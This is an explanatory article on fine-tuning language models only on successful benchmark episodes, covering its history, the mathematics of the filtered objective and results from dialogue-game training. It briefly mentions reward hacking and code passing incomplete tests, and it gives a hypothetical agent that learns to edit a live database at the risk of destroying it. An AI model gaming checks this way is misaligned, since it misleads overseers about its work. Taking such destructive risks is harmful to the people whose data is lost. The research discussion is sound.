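# Fine-tuning language models on successful benchmark episodes: what is learned when failed attempts are discarded

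## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on its successful episodes?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text and then train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, a step called fine-tuning. The examples can come from people, but they often come from models. Researchers let a model attempt tasks from a benchmark, a standard collection of tasks with automatic checks on the results, often trying each task many times. They then fine-tune on the records of the attempts that passed and discard the rest.

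Fine-tuning a model only on its successful episodes is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) or, more plainly, success-only fine-tuning. The obvious alternative is all-attempts training, which uses both successes and failures. It is usually hard to find out which works better, because projects that start discarding failures tend to change the data source or training method at the same time, so the final score reflects all of those changes.

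### One game of Taboo

An episode is one complete attempt at one instance of a task, from the opening prompt to the end. Word games are convenient examples because their episodes are short. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of games for language models, in which a program called the Game Master passes messages between the players and checks that they follow the rules. In its version of Taboo, one player (the Describer) receives a target word and three related words, and has to get the other player (the Guesser) to say the target without using any of those four words. The Guesser has three tries and sees a new clue after each miss. Every description must begin with "CLUE:" and every guess with "GUESS:".

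*PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) prints a whole episode of a word-guessing game. The target word is "ordinary", and the forbidden words are "common", "normal" and "plain". The Describer opens with "Something that is usual or expected", and the Guesser answers "Norm". The Describer tries again with "Not fancy or special", the Guesser says "Ordinary", and the Game Master records a correct guess and ends the game. The written record of the episode, including the instructions, is called the transcript, or in many papers the "trajectory".

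That episode was successful because the players reached the goal. If the Guesser had instead followed "Norm" with "Usual" and "Average", the three tries would have been used up without anyone breaking a rule, and the episode would count as lost. If the Describer had forgotten to write "CLUE:" at the start, the episode would count as aborted, however good the description was. Chalamalasetti and colleagues show a real game that ended this way, with "israel" as the target. Using a forbidden word also aborts the game. The Describer is told that it will "lose" if it does this, which is a little misleading, because every breach of the rules is scored as an aborted game.

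Lost and aborted games fail in different ways. An aborted game may contain an excellent clue with the wrong label, while a lost game may have no formatting errors. When GPT-3.5 played Taboo against itself in the 2023 tests, it won 30 of 59 games, lost 11 and aborted 18. An outcome filter, which keeps or drops a whole episode based only on its final result, would keep the 30 wins and discard the other 29 games without distinguishing losses from aborted games.

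### From attempts to training data

A model first attempts each task several times, choosing its words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program then scores each attempt. In Taboo, this program is the Game Master. For mathematics, it compares the model's answer with the known answer, and for software, it runs a suite of tests. The outcome filter drops the failures, and the researchers fine-tune on the rest.

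Before training, Horst and colleagues turn each Taboo transcript into two, one per player, because neither player sees the whole game. Each version contains only what that player saw and wrote. Training pipelines for agents (models that act through tools over many steps) also routinely apply loss masking to the tools' output, which keeps the output in the model's context but doesn't train the model to reproduce it.

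The episodes can come from the model being trained or from a different, usually stronger model. When they come from a different model, that model is called the teacher, the model being trained is called the student, and the data is off-policy. Data is on-policy when the current version of the model being trained produced it. Most self-training is only approximately on-policy, because the model changes during fine-tuning while the transcripts stay the same.

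Fine-tuning in the last step normally means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict each next token in a transcript. SFT has no way to mark an example as bad, so the model would learn to imitate a failed episode as faithfully as a successful one. Under success-only fine-tuning, failed episodes therefore affect the model only by being left out. The model also learns to imitate bad moves within successful episodes. For example, the "ordinary" game passes the filter, so a Guesser trained on it learns to answer "Norm" to the first clue as well as "Ordinary" to the second.

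Preference training, by contrast, needs failures. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Human labellers supplied the preferences in the original work, but benchmark outcomes can also supply them. Horst and colleagues pair each won game with a lost or aborted game that started from the same instance. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it needs no new attempts during training. It cannot use a task on which every recorded attempt failed, because there is no success to pair with a failure.

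Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method, so the model keeps making new attempts throughout training and a reward steers it. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts (eight full games per instance in the Playpen experiments). GRPO rewards each attempt relative to the group's average, which makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The model therefore learns from a failure whenever another attempt in the group did better. If all eight fail equally badly, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that task in that round.

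### Where the practice comes from

Training a model on its own successes is an older idea than chat models. In reinforcement learning, "expert iteration" has a program search for good moves, train on them, and search again from a better starting point. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to written reasoning in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write a rationale and an answer for each training question. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. They state their assumption that rationales leading to correct answers are of better quality than the rest.

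They also ran into the main drawback of filtering straight away. Their loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from questions it fails. Their remedy, "rationalization", is to show the model the right answer, ask for a rationale that leads to it, and add that rationale to the training set with the hint removed. With this addition, the method scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

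Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name RFT in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They dropped those with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and added these to the human-written solutions. LLaMA-7B scored 35.9% after training on the human solutions alone, 41.7% with its own samples added, and 49.3% with samples pooled from several models. A 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its own samples. On average, almost 89 of its 100 attempts at a question were correct, but these included fewer than three distinct solutions.

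These gains are real, but they don't show much about the filter's effect. The experiments compared training on more correct solutions with training on fewer, and nobody trained a model on the incorrect ones.

In the same month, August 2023, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues introduced the ReST method in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. They worked on machine translation, where outputs don't divide cleanly into successes and failures, so they scored each translation with a learned reward model (a second network that predicts how people would rate it). In a "Grow" step, the model produces many translations. In a series of "Improve" steps, the researchers fine-tune it on the translations that score above a threshold, which they raise each time, so the model trains on fewer but better translations.

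ReST does contain something close to a test of the filter. On a German-to-English benchmark, the starting model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on all the generated translations along with the original data, unfiltered, brought it to 71.9. Four filtered Improve steps brought it to 77.8. So the selection seems to have done most of the work. Two things count against reading too much into that: the reward model that picked the training data also marked the results, and the filtered version had more rounds of fine-tuning. (Human raters did prefer ReST's translations to those of the ordinary supervised model, but that comparison changes the data as well as the filter.)

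*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, December 2023) treats STaR, RFT and ReST as variants of one loop: generate, filter, fine-tune, repeat. RFT runs the loop once. STaR generates one solution per problem, while the others sample many. ReST continues from the last fine-tuned model, whereas Singh and colleagues return to the base model every round. They found that this did about as well on the training tasks and transferred much better to others. They also tried rationalization, which produced many more solutions with the right answer but the wrong reasoning. With the pass-or-fail reward they use, the loop can be described exactly as a kind of reinforcement learning.

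### The practice in 2026

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls RFT a standard method for training agents, and its scale has grown a great deal since GSM8K. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, September 2026) used RFT to prepare a small model for programming jobs that last for hours. Its tasks come from changes that developers had made to public code repositories. The model receives the code as it stood before the change and a description of what to add, and it succeeds only if every test passes. The training set had 50,000 of these tasks, plus 3,000 harder ones that each chain five tasks together.

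The teacher, Kimi K3, worked through three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The filter kept 14,159 passing trajectories from Claude Code, 13,583 from Codex and 13,078 from OpenClaw. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on all 40,820 with SFT, then went through a round of GRPO on a separate set of 8,000 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the total number of attempts, so the pass rate is unknown. But the 40,820 trajectories can cover at most 40,820 of the 53,000 tasks, so at least 12,180 tasks have no example. The true number is a good deal higher if the teacher solved many tasks in more than one harness, which seems likely.

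The finished model fixed 77.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 43.8% for the base model. That gain comes from the whole pipeline. The ablations (reruns that add or remove one ingredient) cover the chained tasks, the mix of harnesses and an extra reward, but not the filter. Marathoner is good evidence that people doing larger-scale open research still filter by outcome, but it doesn't show whether they should.

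### Why drop the failures?

The reason researchers give most directly is that a model should not learn to imitate errors. Slinko and colleagues say this explicitly, and given how SFT works, it is hard to object to in principle. Another reason is that the extra data takes no human effort, as Yuan and colleagues stress, because a program assigns the labels. Gulcehre and colleagues also describe their method as simple and stable, with few settings to tune. Singh and colleagues point out that online reinforcement learning, by contrast, has to keep generating new samples from a changing model, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. A fixed file of transcripts also lets researchers look for reward hacking (earning the success label in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) before they train on it. For machine-made tasks, Zhang and colleagues add that a passing attempt proves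 the task can be solved.

Only the first of these is an argument against training on failed episodes. Low cost and stability are advantages of SFT over reinforcement learning, but training on all attempts has them too, and it doesn't need labels for which attempts succeeded. The case for filtering therefore depends mostly on how much harm the failures would do, and so on what they contain. Slinko and colleagues examined 20 software trajectories by hand and found that even in the unsuccessful ones, no more than 24% of the steps were mistakes. SWE-smith, the large public dataset they worked with, grew out of a project that had discarded about 61% of its runs.

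On the other hand, a sample chosen for success may give a distorted picture of the task. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) notes that easy questions come to dominate because a model produces more correct answers to them, so more of its answers are kept. The GPT-3.5 Taboo games show a mild version of this, with common target words making up 20 of the 59 games but 13 of the 30 wins. Keeping only distinct solutions, as Yuan and colleagues did, should reduce the effect. Hard questions can disappear altogether. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a mathematics model and found that it nearly always failed on about 18% of the problems. Their training runs sampled 16 attempts per problem and dropped any problem without a correct attempt. They argue that discarding failed attempts also removes a record of how reasoning breaks down,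 such as slips in calculation, missing assumptions and formulas used in the wrong place.

Luck distorts the sample too. Gulcehre and colleagues warn that filtering by a threshold can favour risky behaviour in environments that involve chance, because a gamble that paid off looks the same as a sound decision. They set the problem aside because they treat translation as a task without chance. In Taboo, however, a Guesser may hit on the word by luck after a poor clue. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains groups of cooperating models, changes the ReST recipe for this reason. It first looks for sequences of actions that reliably lead to good rewards, then picks the best transcript that follows one of them.

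## What does discarding failures do to the training objective?

An outcome filter changes which episodes the model is trained to imitate, but not how fine-tuning works. The filter's effect on the objective therefore depends on how often each kind of episode appears in the filtered data.

### The filtered distribution

A model attempting a task produces some episodes more often than others. Let p(episode | task) be the probability of a particular episode, and let P(success | task) be the combined probability of all the successful ones, which is the model's success rate on that task. The episodes that pass the filter follow a new distribution, q:

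q(episode | task) = p(episode | task) × 1[success] / P(success | task)

The term 1[success] is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for any other, and dividing by the success rate makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, writing a clumsy solution in 8% and an elegant one in 2%. Under q, these solutions have probabilities of 80% and 20%. Filtering multiplies both probabilities by ten, so the clumsy solution is still four times as likely as the elegant one.

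SFT raises the average log-probability of the kept episodes, which is highest when the model's distribution equals the filtered distribution q. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT on successes as minimising the cross-entropy between q and the model. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for fitting one distribution to another. The remaining mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the model, which is zero only when the two agree. If the model produced the episodes itself, this divergence starts at exactly minus the logarithm of its success rate, because every kept episode is 1/P(success) times as likely under q as under the model. This is 2.3 for a task solved 10% of the time and 0.1 for one solved 90% of the time.

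A model that matched q exactly would solve every training task, provided that its output alone determines whether it succeeds. Math problems meet this condition because the same answer always gets the same score. In practice, trained models fall well short of q because training uses only a few samples per task, and the formula doesn't cover new tasks.

### Which way the gradient points

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps along a gradient (written ∇), the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. SFT on successes follows the gradient of the log-probability of the kept episodes. But researchers want to raise the success rate, and its gradient isn't obviously the same.

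The success rate is the sum of p(episode | task) over the successful episodes, so the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of that sum divided by the sum. The next step is what *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the log-derivative trick: ∇p equals p × ∇log p. Substituting this in gives

∇ log P(success | task) = sum over successful episodes of [p(episode | task) / P(success | task)] × ∇ log p(episode | task)

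The fraction in square brackets is q, so the right-hand side is the average of ∇ log p over successful episodes, which is the SFT gradient. For a single task, a small SFT step on the model's own successes therefore also raises the log of its success rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves this identity and builds a reinforcement learning method, MaxRL, on it.

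The identity holds only if the current model generated the episodes by sampling at its true probabilities, and if the token log-probabilities are summed over each episode. The SFT objective in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) averages the log-probabilities instead, which gives each token in a long solution less weight than a token in a short one. Masking the loss on tool output is consistent with the derivation, because the probability of that text doesn't depend on the model's parameters and so contributes nothing to the gradient.

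With many tasks, the training objective depends on how researchers weight them. If they simply pool all the kept episodes, each task contributes in proportion to its success rate, P. This multiplies the task's gradient, ∇ log P, by P, which gives ∇P, so a training step pushes up the average success rate across tasks. If researchers instead give every task the same total weight, the step pushes up the average log of the success rate. That objective puts far more weight on rarely solved tasks, because going from 1% to 2% improves the logarithm as much as going from 50% to 100%.

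### An easy task and a hard one

If a model attempts two tasks ten times each, and solves one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, it will typically succeed nine times on the easy task and once on the hard one. Discarding the failures then reduces the hard task's share of the data from half to a tenth.

If a separate adjustable number (a logit) controls the chance of success on each task, the easy and hard tasks receive equal total pushes at the first training step, even though nine of the ten successful transcripts come from the easy task. Each successful episode raises its task's logit in proportion to one minus the current success rate, which is 90% for the easy task and 10% for the hard one. The nine easy successes therefore contribute 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the single hard success contributes 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Each easy transcript contributes less because it mostly shows the model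 what it already does.

In a real model, however, all tasks share the same parameters, so the model also learns the length, vocabulary and habits of the nine easy transcripts, and those will influence how it approaches the hard task. The mix of transcripts in the file therefore matters more, and it can be quite lopsided. In the sample of mathematics problems that Deng and colleagues examined, about 40% were ones the model almost always solved.

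The hard task may also be missing from the file by chance. At a 10% success rate, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), leaving no examples of the task. More attempts would make this rarer but use more compute.

Training methods vary greatly in how they weight the two tasks. The table shows how strongly each method weights the gradient of each task's success rate, using formulas from Tajwar and colleagues. Only the ratio within a row matters.

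| Method | Task solved 90% of the time | Task solved 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled successes | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Successes averaged within each task, ten attempts | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Log success rate, unlimited attempts | 1.1 | 10 |

GRPO gives these two tasks the same weight because its usual version divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, which is the same for success rates of 90% and 10%. Averaging over the successes within each task would give the hard task a weight of 10, but there is a 35% chance that it has no successes to average, which reduces the weight to 6.5.

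Tajwar and colleagues tested whether the weighting matters. They trained a model with about 3 million parameters to solve mazes, and compared MaxRL with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that maximises expected success. MaxRL differs from RLOO by one line of code, which divides by the task's average success rate. RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with four. On GSM8K, where a 360-million-parameter model trained on the same problems up to 50 times, MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook the other methods after about 30 passes.

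That is a clean comparison of two objectives, and I expect the weighting to matter for success-only fine-tuning as well. But both methods kept generating new attempts and also used the failures, so the effect may be larger or smaller for SFT on a fixed dataset.

### What the failures would add

The probabilities of all possible episodes, good and bad, add up to 1 however the parameters change. The average of ∇ log p over the model's own episodes is therefore zero, and the successes and failures must cancel:

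P(success) × average gradient over successes = −P(failure) × average gradient over failures

The average log-probability gradient over failures points in exactly the opposite direction from the average over successes. At the first training step, with unlimited fresh episodes from the model itself, lowering the probability of failures would therefore move the model's parameters in the same direction as raising the probability of successes.

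The same equation implies that if a model trains on all of its own fresh episodes, the expected first step is zero, because the model is learning to imitate what it already does. In self-training, the whole training signal therefore comes from the filter. The ReST results fit this reasonably well, since training on unfiltered translations barely raised the average reward.

With few samples, the cancellation is approximate. A handful of successes will share accidental features, such as an opening phrase, and SFT will reinforce those along with whatever made the episodes succeed. If the failures have the same opening phrase, subtracting their gradients cancels its reinforcement. Tajwar and colleagues subtract the average gradient over all attempts. With one success in ten attempts, the success gets a weight of +0.9 and each failure gets −0.1. The expected direction of the gradient stays the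 same, and in their measurements the subtraction generally made the gradient less noisy, especially with few attempts per task.

The argument also weakens after the first step. The model changes but the stored episodes don't, so they no longer show which mistakes it makes. Le Roux and colleagues point out that training on positive examples alone is stable because the objective has a maximum, but that it keeps the model close to the one that produced the data. Researchers have to sample again to move the model much further. Objectives that lower the probability of stored failures can also move it further, but may become unstable.

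The biggest change comes when a teacher supplies the episodes. The average gradient over all of the teacher's episodes isn't zero for the student, because imitating them moves the student towards the teacher. Suppose a student solves 10% of the tasks and its teacher solves 60%. Without any filter, a student that copied every episode perfectly would reach 60%. If it perfectly copied only the successes, it would reach 100% on tasks where the text determines the outcome and the teacher sometimes succeeds, but the filter would also discard 40% of the transcripts. Real students copy imperfectly, and the discarded transcripts may contain many good steps. Theory doesn't settle whether the benefit of filtering outweighs this loss, so it has to be tested experimentally.

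### A lower bound on the success rate

The gradient identity describes one small step. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) adapts a bound from older work on reinforcement learning to cover longer training.

Call the model that produced the data the old model, with success rate s, and the model in training the new one. The new model's success rate can be written as an average over the old model's episodes, in which each success counts u = p_new(episode) / p_old(episode) and each failure counts zero. For any positive number u, it is true that u ≥ 1 + log u. Replacing u with the smaller quantity gives

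new success rate ≥ s × (1 + average of log[p_new(episode) / p_old(episode)] over successful episodes)

SFT on successful episodes raises a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises directly. The old model's probabilities are fixed, so the only part of this bound that training can change is the average log-probability of the successful episodes, which is the SFT objective.

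When the new model equals the old one, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the bound equals the true success rate. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) concludes that a model that improves the bound from this starting point must also improve the true success rate. This guarantee applies to the average over all possible successes, so it doesn't cover a model that raises the log-probability of a small training file by memorising it.

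The bound loosens as the ratio moves away from 1. At u = 2, the two sides of the inequality are 2 and 1.7, and at u = 10 they are 10 and 3.3. If the old model solved a task 10% of the time, a perfect fit to q makes every success ten times as likely. The bound guarantees a success rate of only 33%, but the actual rate would be 100% if the text determines the outcome.

With a teacher's data, the bound may be useless from the beginning. Suppose a successful transcript has 1,000 tokens and the student gives each one a probability 10% lower than the teacher does. The log of the ratio is then about −105, and the bound guarantees only a success rate of at least −104 times s, which every model satisfies because a success rate can't be negative. The result is good theoretical support for training a model on its own recent successes, but we can conclude little from it about a case like Marathoner,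 where a small student learned from the transcripts of a much larger model.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) also stress in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the bound loosens as the model drifts. They omit the constant term, as Qin and Springenberg do in their final version. Without that term, the inequality is true but trivial, because a success rate is never negative and the logarithm of a probability is never positive.

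### Two actions over several rounds

Chance in the environment limits how much a single round of filtering can improve the model. If a task has two possible actions that succeed 60% and 30% of the time, and the model starts by choosing each equally often, its success rate is 45%. In an ideal round, with unlimited attempts and a perfect fit to the kept episodes, the filter keeps twice as many examples of the better action as of the worse one. The odds of choosing the better action move from 1:1 to 2:1, and the success rate rises to 50%. A second round, with new attempts from the updated model, moves the odds to 4:1 and the success rate to 54%.

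Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by the ratio of the two success rates. Over many rounds, the model approaches the best policy, choosing the better action every time, but after one round it still chooses the worse action a third of the time. RFT runs only one round, but if the actions succeeded 60% and 55% of the time, it would take 27 ideal rounds to reach odds of 10:1.

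Qin and Springenberg use a similar example, with actions that succeed 100% and 50% of the time, and also get odds of 2:1 after filtering. They say the model doesn't always choose the better action because SFT can't use knowledge from failures. Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies each kept episode's weight by the ratio of its probability under a recent copy of the model to its probability under the old one. With this weighting, the model in the example learns to choose the better action every time.

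This works because weighting the old successes in this way gives the same distribution as sampling new attempts from the current model and keeping only the successes. The method therefore imitates further rounds without running them. However, the weights can become extreme for long transcripts, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them.

They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from a Gemini model. The trained model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three questions out of 30. Its scores were also higher than those of ordinary SFT on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (64.1% compared with 60.6%), and on MATH-500 (94.8% compared with 94.4%). They had no access to Gemini's probabilities and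 used Qwen's initial probabilities instead, so the weights differed from those in the theory. The results are encouraging for the method but don't measure the effect of dropping failures, since both models trained on the same curated transcripts.

### A risky action and a safe one

Success rates don't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose an agent has to repair a database and can either edit the live copy or work on a backup. Editing the live copy succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise destroys the data. Working on the backup succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise does no harm.

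If the agent starts by choosing the risky and safe options equally often, the filter keeps six risky successes for every five safe ones. One ideal round of training on the kept episodes raises the share of risky choices from 50% to about 55%, and further rounds raise it more. The filter removes every episode in which a failed edit did damage, so the kept transcripts would be identical if those edits had done none.

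Suppose a success is worth 1, a harmless failure 0 and a destroyed database −10. The risky action is then worth −3.4 on average and the safe one 0.5. Filtering raises the agent's success rate slightly, from 55% to 55.5%, but lowers the average value of its choices from −1.45 to −1.63. The pass-or-fail score was the wrong measure of what people wanted because it treats a destroyed database the same as a harmless failure.

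Weighting episodes instead of filtering them could fix this. In reward-weighted fine-tuning, the bound holds only if no weight is negative. Adding 10 to every value meets this condition and gives a success a weight of 11, a harmless failure 10 and a destroyed database 0. The total weight is then 6.6 for the risky action and 10.5 for the safe one, so training favours the safe action. This works only because the harmless failures stay in the training data, and an outcome filter would remove them.

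### When a good result was luck

A related problem arose earlier in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. One popular approach, of which the Decision Transformer is the best-known example, trains a model to predict actions from the result that followed them. At test time, researchers specify a good result and the model produces the actions that tended to come before it. Success-only fine-tuning is a simple version of this approach in which success is the only result that can be requested.

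*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues) explains that these methods tend to perform poorly in highly random environments, where an occasional high score may be due more to chance than to the actions. For example, a game might offer either a certain 1 point or a gamble that pays 5 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The certain point is the better choice because the gamble is worth only 0.5 points on average, but every episode that scored 5 points contains the gamble. A model trained to imitate those episodes would always gamble. If it had previously chosen each option half the time, its average score would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

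This problem depends on randomness in the game, which the model can't control. If the game were deterministic, repeating the actions from a 5-point episode would score 5 points again. The model's own randomness in choosing words doesn't cause the problem, because training can change those choices.

The effect of filtering also depends on what counts as success. The filter in this example raised the chance of scoring 5 points from 5% to 10% but lowered the average score. When only passing or failing matters, the lower bound still applies in a random environment, because chance events have the same probabilities under the old and new models and cancel out of the ratio. An ideal round of filtering therefore can't reduce the success rate. Luck only slows the learning, as it did with the two actions that succeeded 60% and 30% of the time.

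Dialogue games such as Taboo involve this kind of chance, because each player depends on a partner whose replies vary. By contrast, a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests would normally pass them again, so repeating the attempt wouldn't reveal the fault.

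## What happened when models were trained on won dialogue games?

Horst and colleagues built Playpen to find out whether a language model can learn anything generally useful by playing dialogue games. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on games that other models had won. Its score doubled on new instances of those games. On games it hadn't trained on, its average score didn't improve, and it got worse at following ordinary instructions. They also tried DPO and GRPO, which train on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

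### Scoring the games

The games come from clembench, where the Game Master aborts a game if a player keeps sending invalid messages. Each completed game gets a quality score from 0 to 100, which Chalamalasetti and colleagues defined separately for each game. In Taboo, the score is 100 divided by the number of guesses, or 0 if all three guesses fail, so the "ordinary" game scores 50.

The overall measure, the clemscore, multiplies the average quality by the share of games played. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), an entry in a later contest built on Playpen, defines "played" as the percentage of episodes that the evaluator did not mark as aborted. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B played 58.50% of the games in the training set with an average quality of 33.15, so its clemscore was 0.585 × 33.15 = 19.39. A model can therefore raise its clemscore either by playing better or by breaking fewer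 rules.

Horst and colleagues trained on seven games:

- Taboo.
- ImageGame, in which one player describes a grid of characters and the other redraws it.
- ReferenceGame, in which one player describes one of three grids and the other has to pick it out.
- PrivateShared, in which the model plays a customer giving details to a travel agent, and the Game Master interrupts to ask which details the agent already knows.
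- Wordle, in which the player has six tries to find a five-letter word, and two variants that add a clue or a second player who comments on each guess.

The held-out games were Codenames, a text adventure called Adventure Game, two question-asking games (GuessWhat and MatchIt) and three versions of Map Navigation, in which the player explores a set of rooms. The paper counts eight held-out games, but names and reports only seven. In some of these games, a game also counts as aborted if the player runs out of turns, so a low completion rate doesn't always mean the model got the format wrong.

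### Choosing the transcripts

The training data came from a public archive of clembench games played by many different models, so it was off-policy. Horst and colleagues discarded the lost and aborted games. The 7,079 successful episodes they report are training samples cut from 2,077 transcripts, as their appendix shows. A game with three turns, for example, becomes three samples: the first turn, the first two turns, and the whole game.

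The final model was trained for 700 steps with four samples per step, which covered only about 40% of the samples. Models trained for longer fitted the games more closely but generalised less well.

Horst and colleagues selected transcripts by source model, game and outcome. They tried more than 30 versions of the dataset and found that training on wins by the ten best models led to better play than training on wins by all models. They also balanced the number of transcripts from each game, giving preference to models that ranked higher on the leaderboard. The final score therefore reflects the choice of source models as well as the removal of failed attempts.

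The researchers also edited some of the winning transcripts. In Wordle, the Game Master sometimes asks a player to replace an invalid guess. The researchers removed these exchanges from the won games so that the model wouldn't learn to make the same mistakes. Filtering by outcome alone would have kept these exchanges in the training data.

ImageGame's older rules let a player add "what is your next instruction" to a message, but the newer rules treat this as a formatting error. A model trained on the original transcripts would have learned to give correct instructions but also to add this phrase, so every game would have been aborted. Removing the phrase from the transcripts made the old successes usable again.

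In PrivateShared, the early models learned to say "no" almost every time, even though the answers they were trained on were correct. At the start of a game, the travel agent knows nothing, so "no" is the right answer to every question about what the agent knows. Merging each block of questions into a single sample reduced the number of "no" answers in the data.

### "Filled as T"

The most serious flaw was in ReferenceGame. The older versions of its prompt included a worked example in which a T-shaped grid was described as "Filled as T". In about 53% of the successful episodes, the first player described the target in exactly these words, although none of the real grids was T-shaped.

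These episodes passed the filter because the second player chooses among three grids and would be right a third of the time by guessing. The filter removed some of the bad descriptions, but it can't have removed most of their influence. In the best case, where copied descriptions told the guesser nothing and every game with a different description succeeded, the filter would have reduced the share of copied descriptions from 77% of all attempts to 53% of those it kept.

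Horst and colleagues judged the older ReferenceGame data too poor to use and replaced it with episodes from version 1.6 of the benchmark, whose prompt contains no examples. They held back 20–30% of these for testing, which left 324 training samples. They found some of the problems in ReferenceGame, ImageGame and PrivateShared only by training models and looking at the results, which suggests that checking the success labels alone would have missed them.

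The new prompt removed the phrase that players were copying, but they still had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, so other kinds of poor description can still pass the filter. After training, the model's success rate in ReferenceGame rose from 38.89% to 46.67%, which is still not far above the 33% expected from random guessing.

### Results on the games

The table gives the main results. "General QA" is the average of two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

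| Model | Trained games (clemscore) | Held-out games (clemscore) | General QA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 19.39 | 24.58 | 41.86 | 76.88 |
| SFT on wins | 40.11 | 22.53 | 29.95 | 67.25 |
| SFT, then DPO on whole games | 32.33 | 19.50 | 26.57 | 68.39 |
| SFT, then DPO on single turns | 39.65 | 23.81 | 31.61 | 70.00 |
| GRPO | 24.89 | 33.92 | 41.52 | 76.67 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.30 | 31.81 | 42.82 | 75.77 |
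| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 37.24 | 47.37 | 60.56 | 85.16 |
| SFT on wins | 53.60 | 54.40 | 44.91 | 79.38 |

After SFT, the 8B model completed 70.48% of the trained games, up from 58.50%, and its average quality rose from 33.15 to 56.91. Two games account for most of the gain. In PrivateShared, quality rose from 23.48 to 97.13. In ImageGame, completion rose from 67.8% to 100% and quality from 54.62 to 94.49. Taboo improved only from 31.92 to 37.50, and in plain Wordle the model completed more games but still scored almost nothing (1.18). The model seems to have learned the conventions of the more regular games much better than it learned to guess words.

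The fall on held-out games, from 24.58 to 22.53, depends on the scoring method. The clemscore averages completion rates and quality separately across the games and then multiplies the two averages, so it ignores whether a model plays well in the games it usually completes. A simple alternative is to score every aborted episode as zero, average within each game, and then average across the games. Applied to the per-game results in the appendix, this method gives 24.5 before SFT and 25.4 after it, a small rise. On the trained games, it gives 19.2 and 42.8, so the gain there appears under both methods.

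Horst and colleagues noticed that running the same model on a different type of GPU could change its results by up to 5 percentage points. They used one type for all the final game tests, but a 2-point difference from a single training run is still weak evidence that SFT on wins made the model worse at the held-out games. I would conclude only that it brought no general improvement on them.

This average combines large losses in some games with large gains in others. In Adventure Game, the completion rate fell by half, from 35.94% to 17.97%, and quality fell from 33.85 to 15.62. The trained model often rambled without giving its next action. In basic Map Navigation, completion rose from 36% to 68%, and in GuessWhat, quality rose from 11.73 to 30.82.

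*Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same game collection, also found uneven transfer. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 15 player roles, using 585 successful transcripts per role. Training on one game sometimes improved play in a second, while training on the second worsened play in the first. For some games, training on a different game helped more than training on the game itself. Adventure Game was again the hardest to improve through training on other roles, and all 14 models trained that way did worse at it than the model before fine-tuning. Training on games about grids and spaces transferred best, in some cases even to word games such as Taboo.

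The effect of success-only training on unseen games varies a good deal from game to game, so an average over seven of them could easily have been a few points higher or lower with a different selection.

### The larger model

The 70-billion-parameter Llama also improved on the held-out games, from 47.37 to 54.40, the best held-out score in the study. It completed 85.57% of them, up from 82.29%, and its average quality rose from 57.57 to 63.57. Training only on wins, without new play, can therefore improve a model on games it wasn't trained on.

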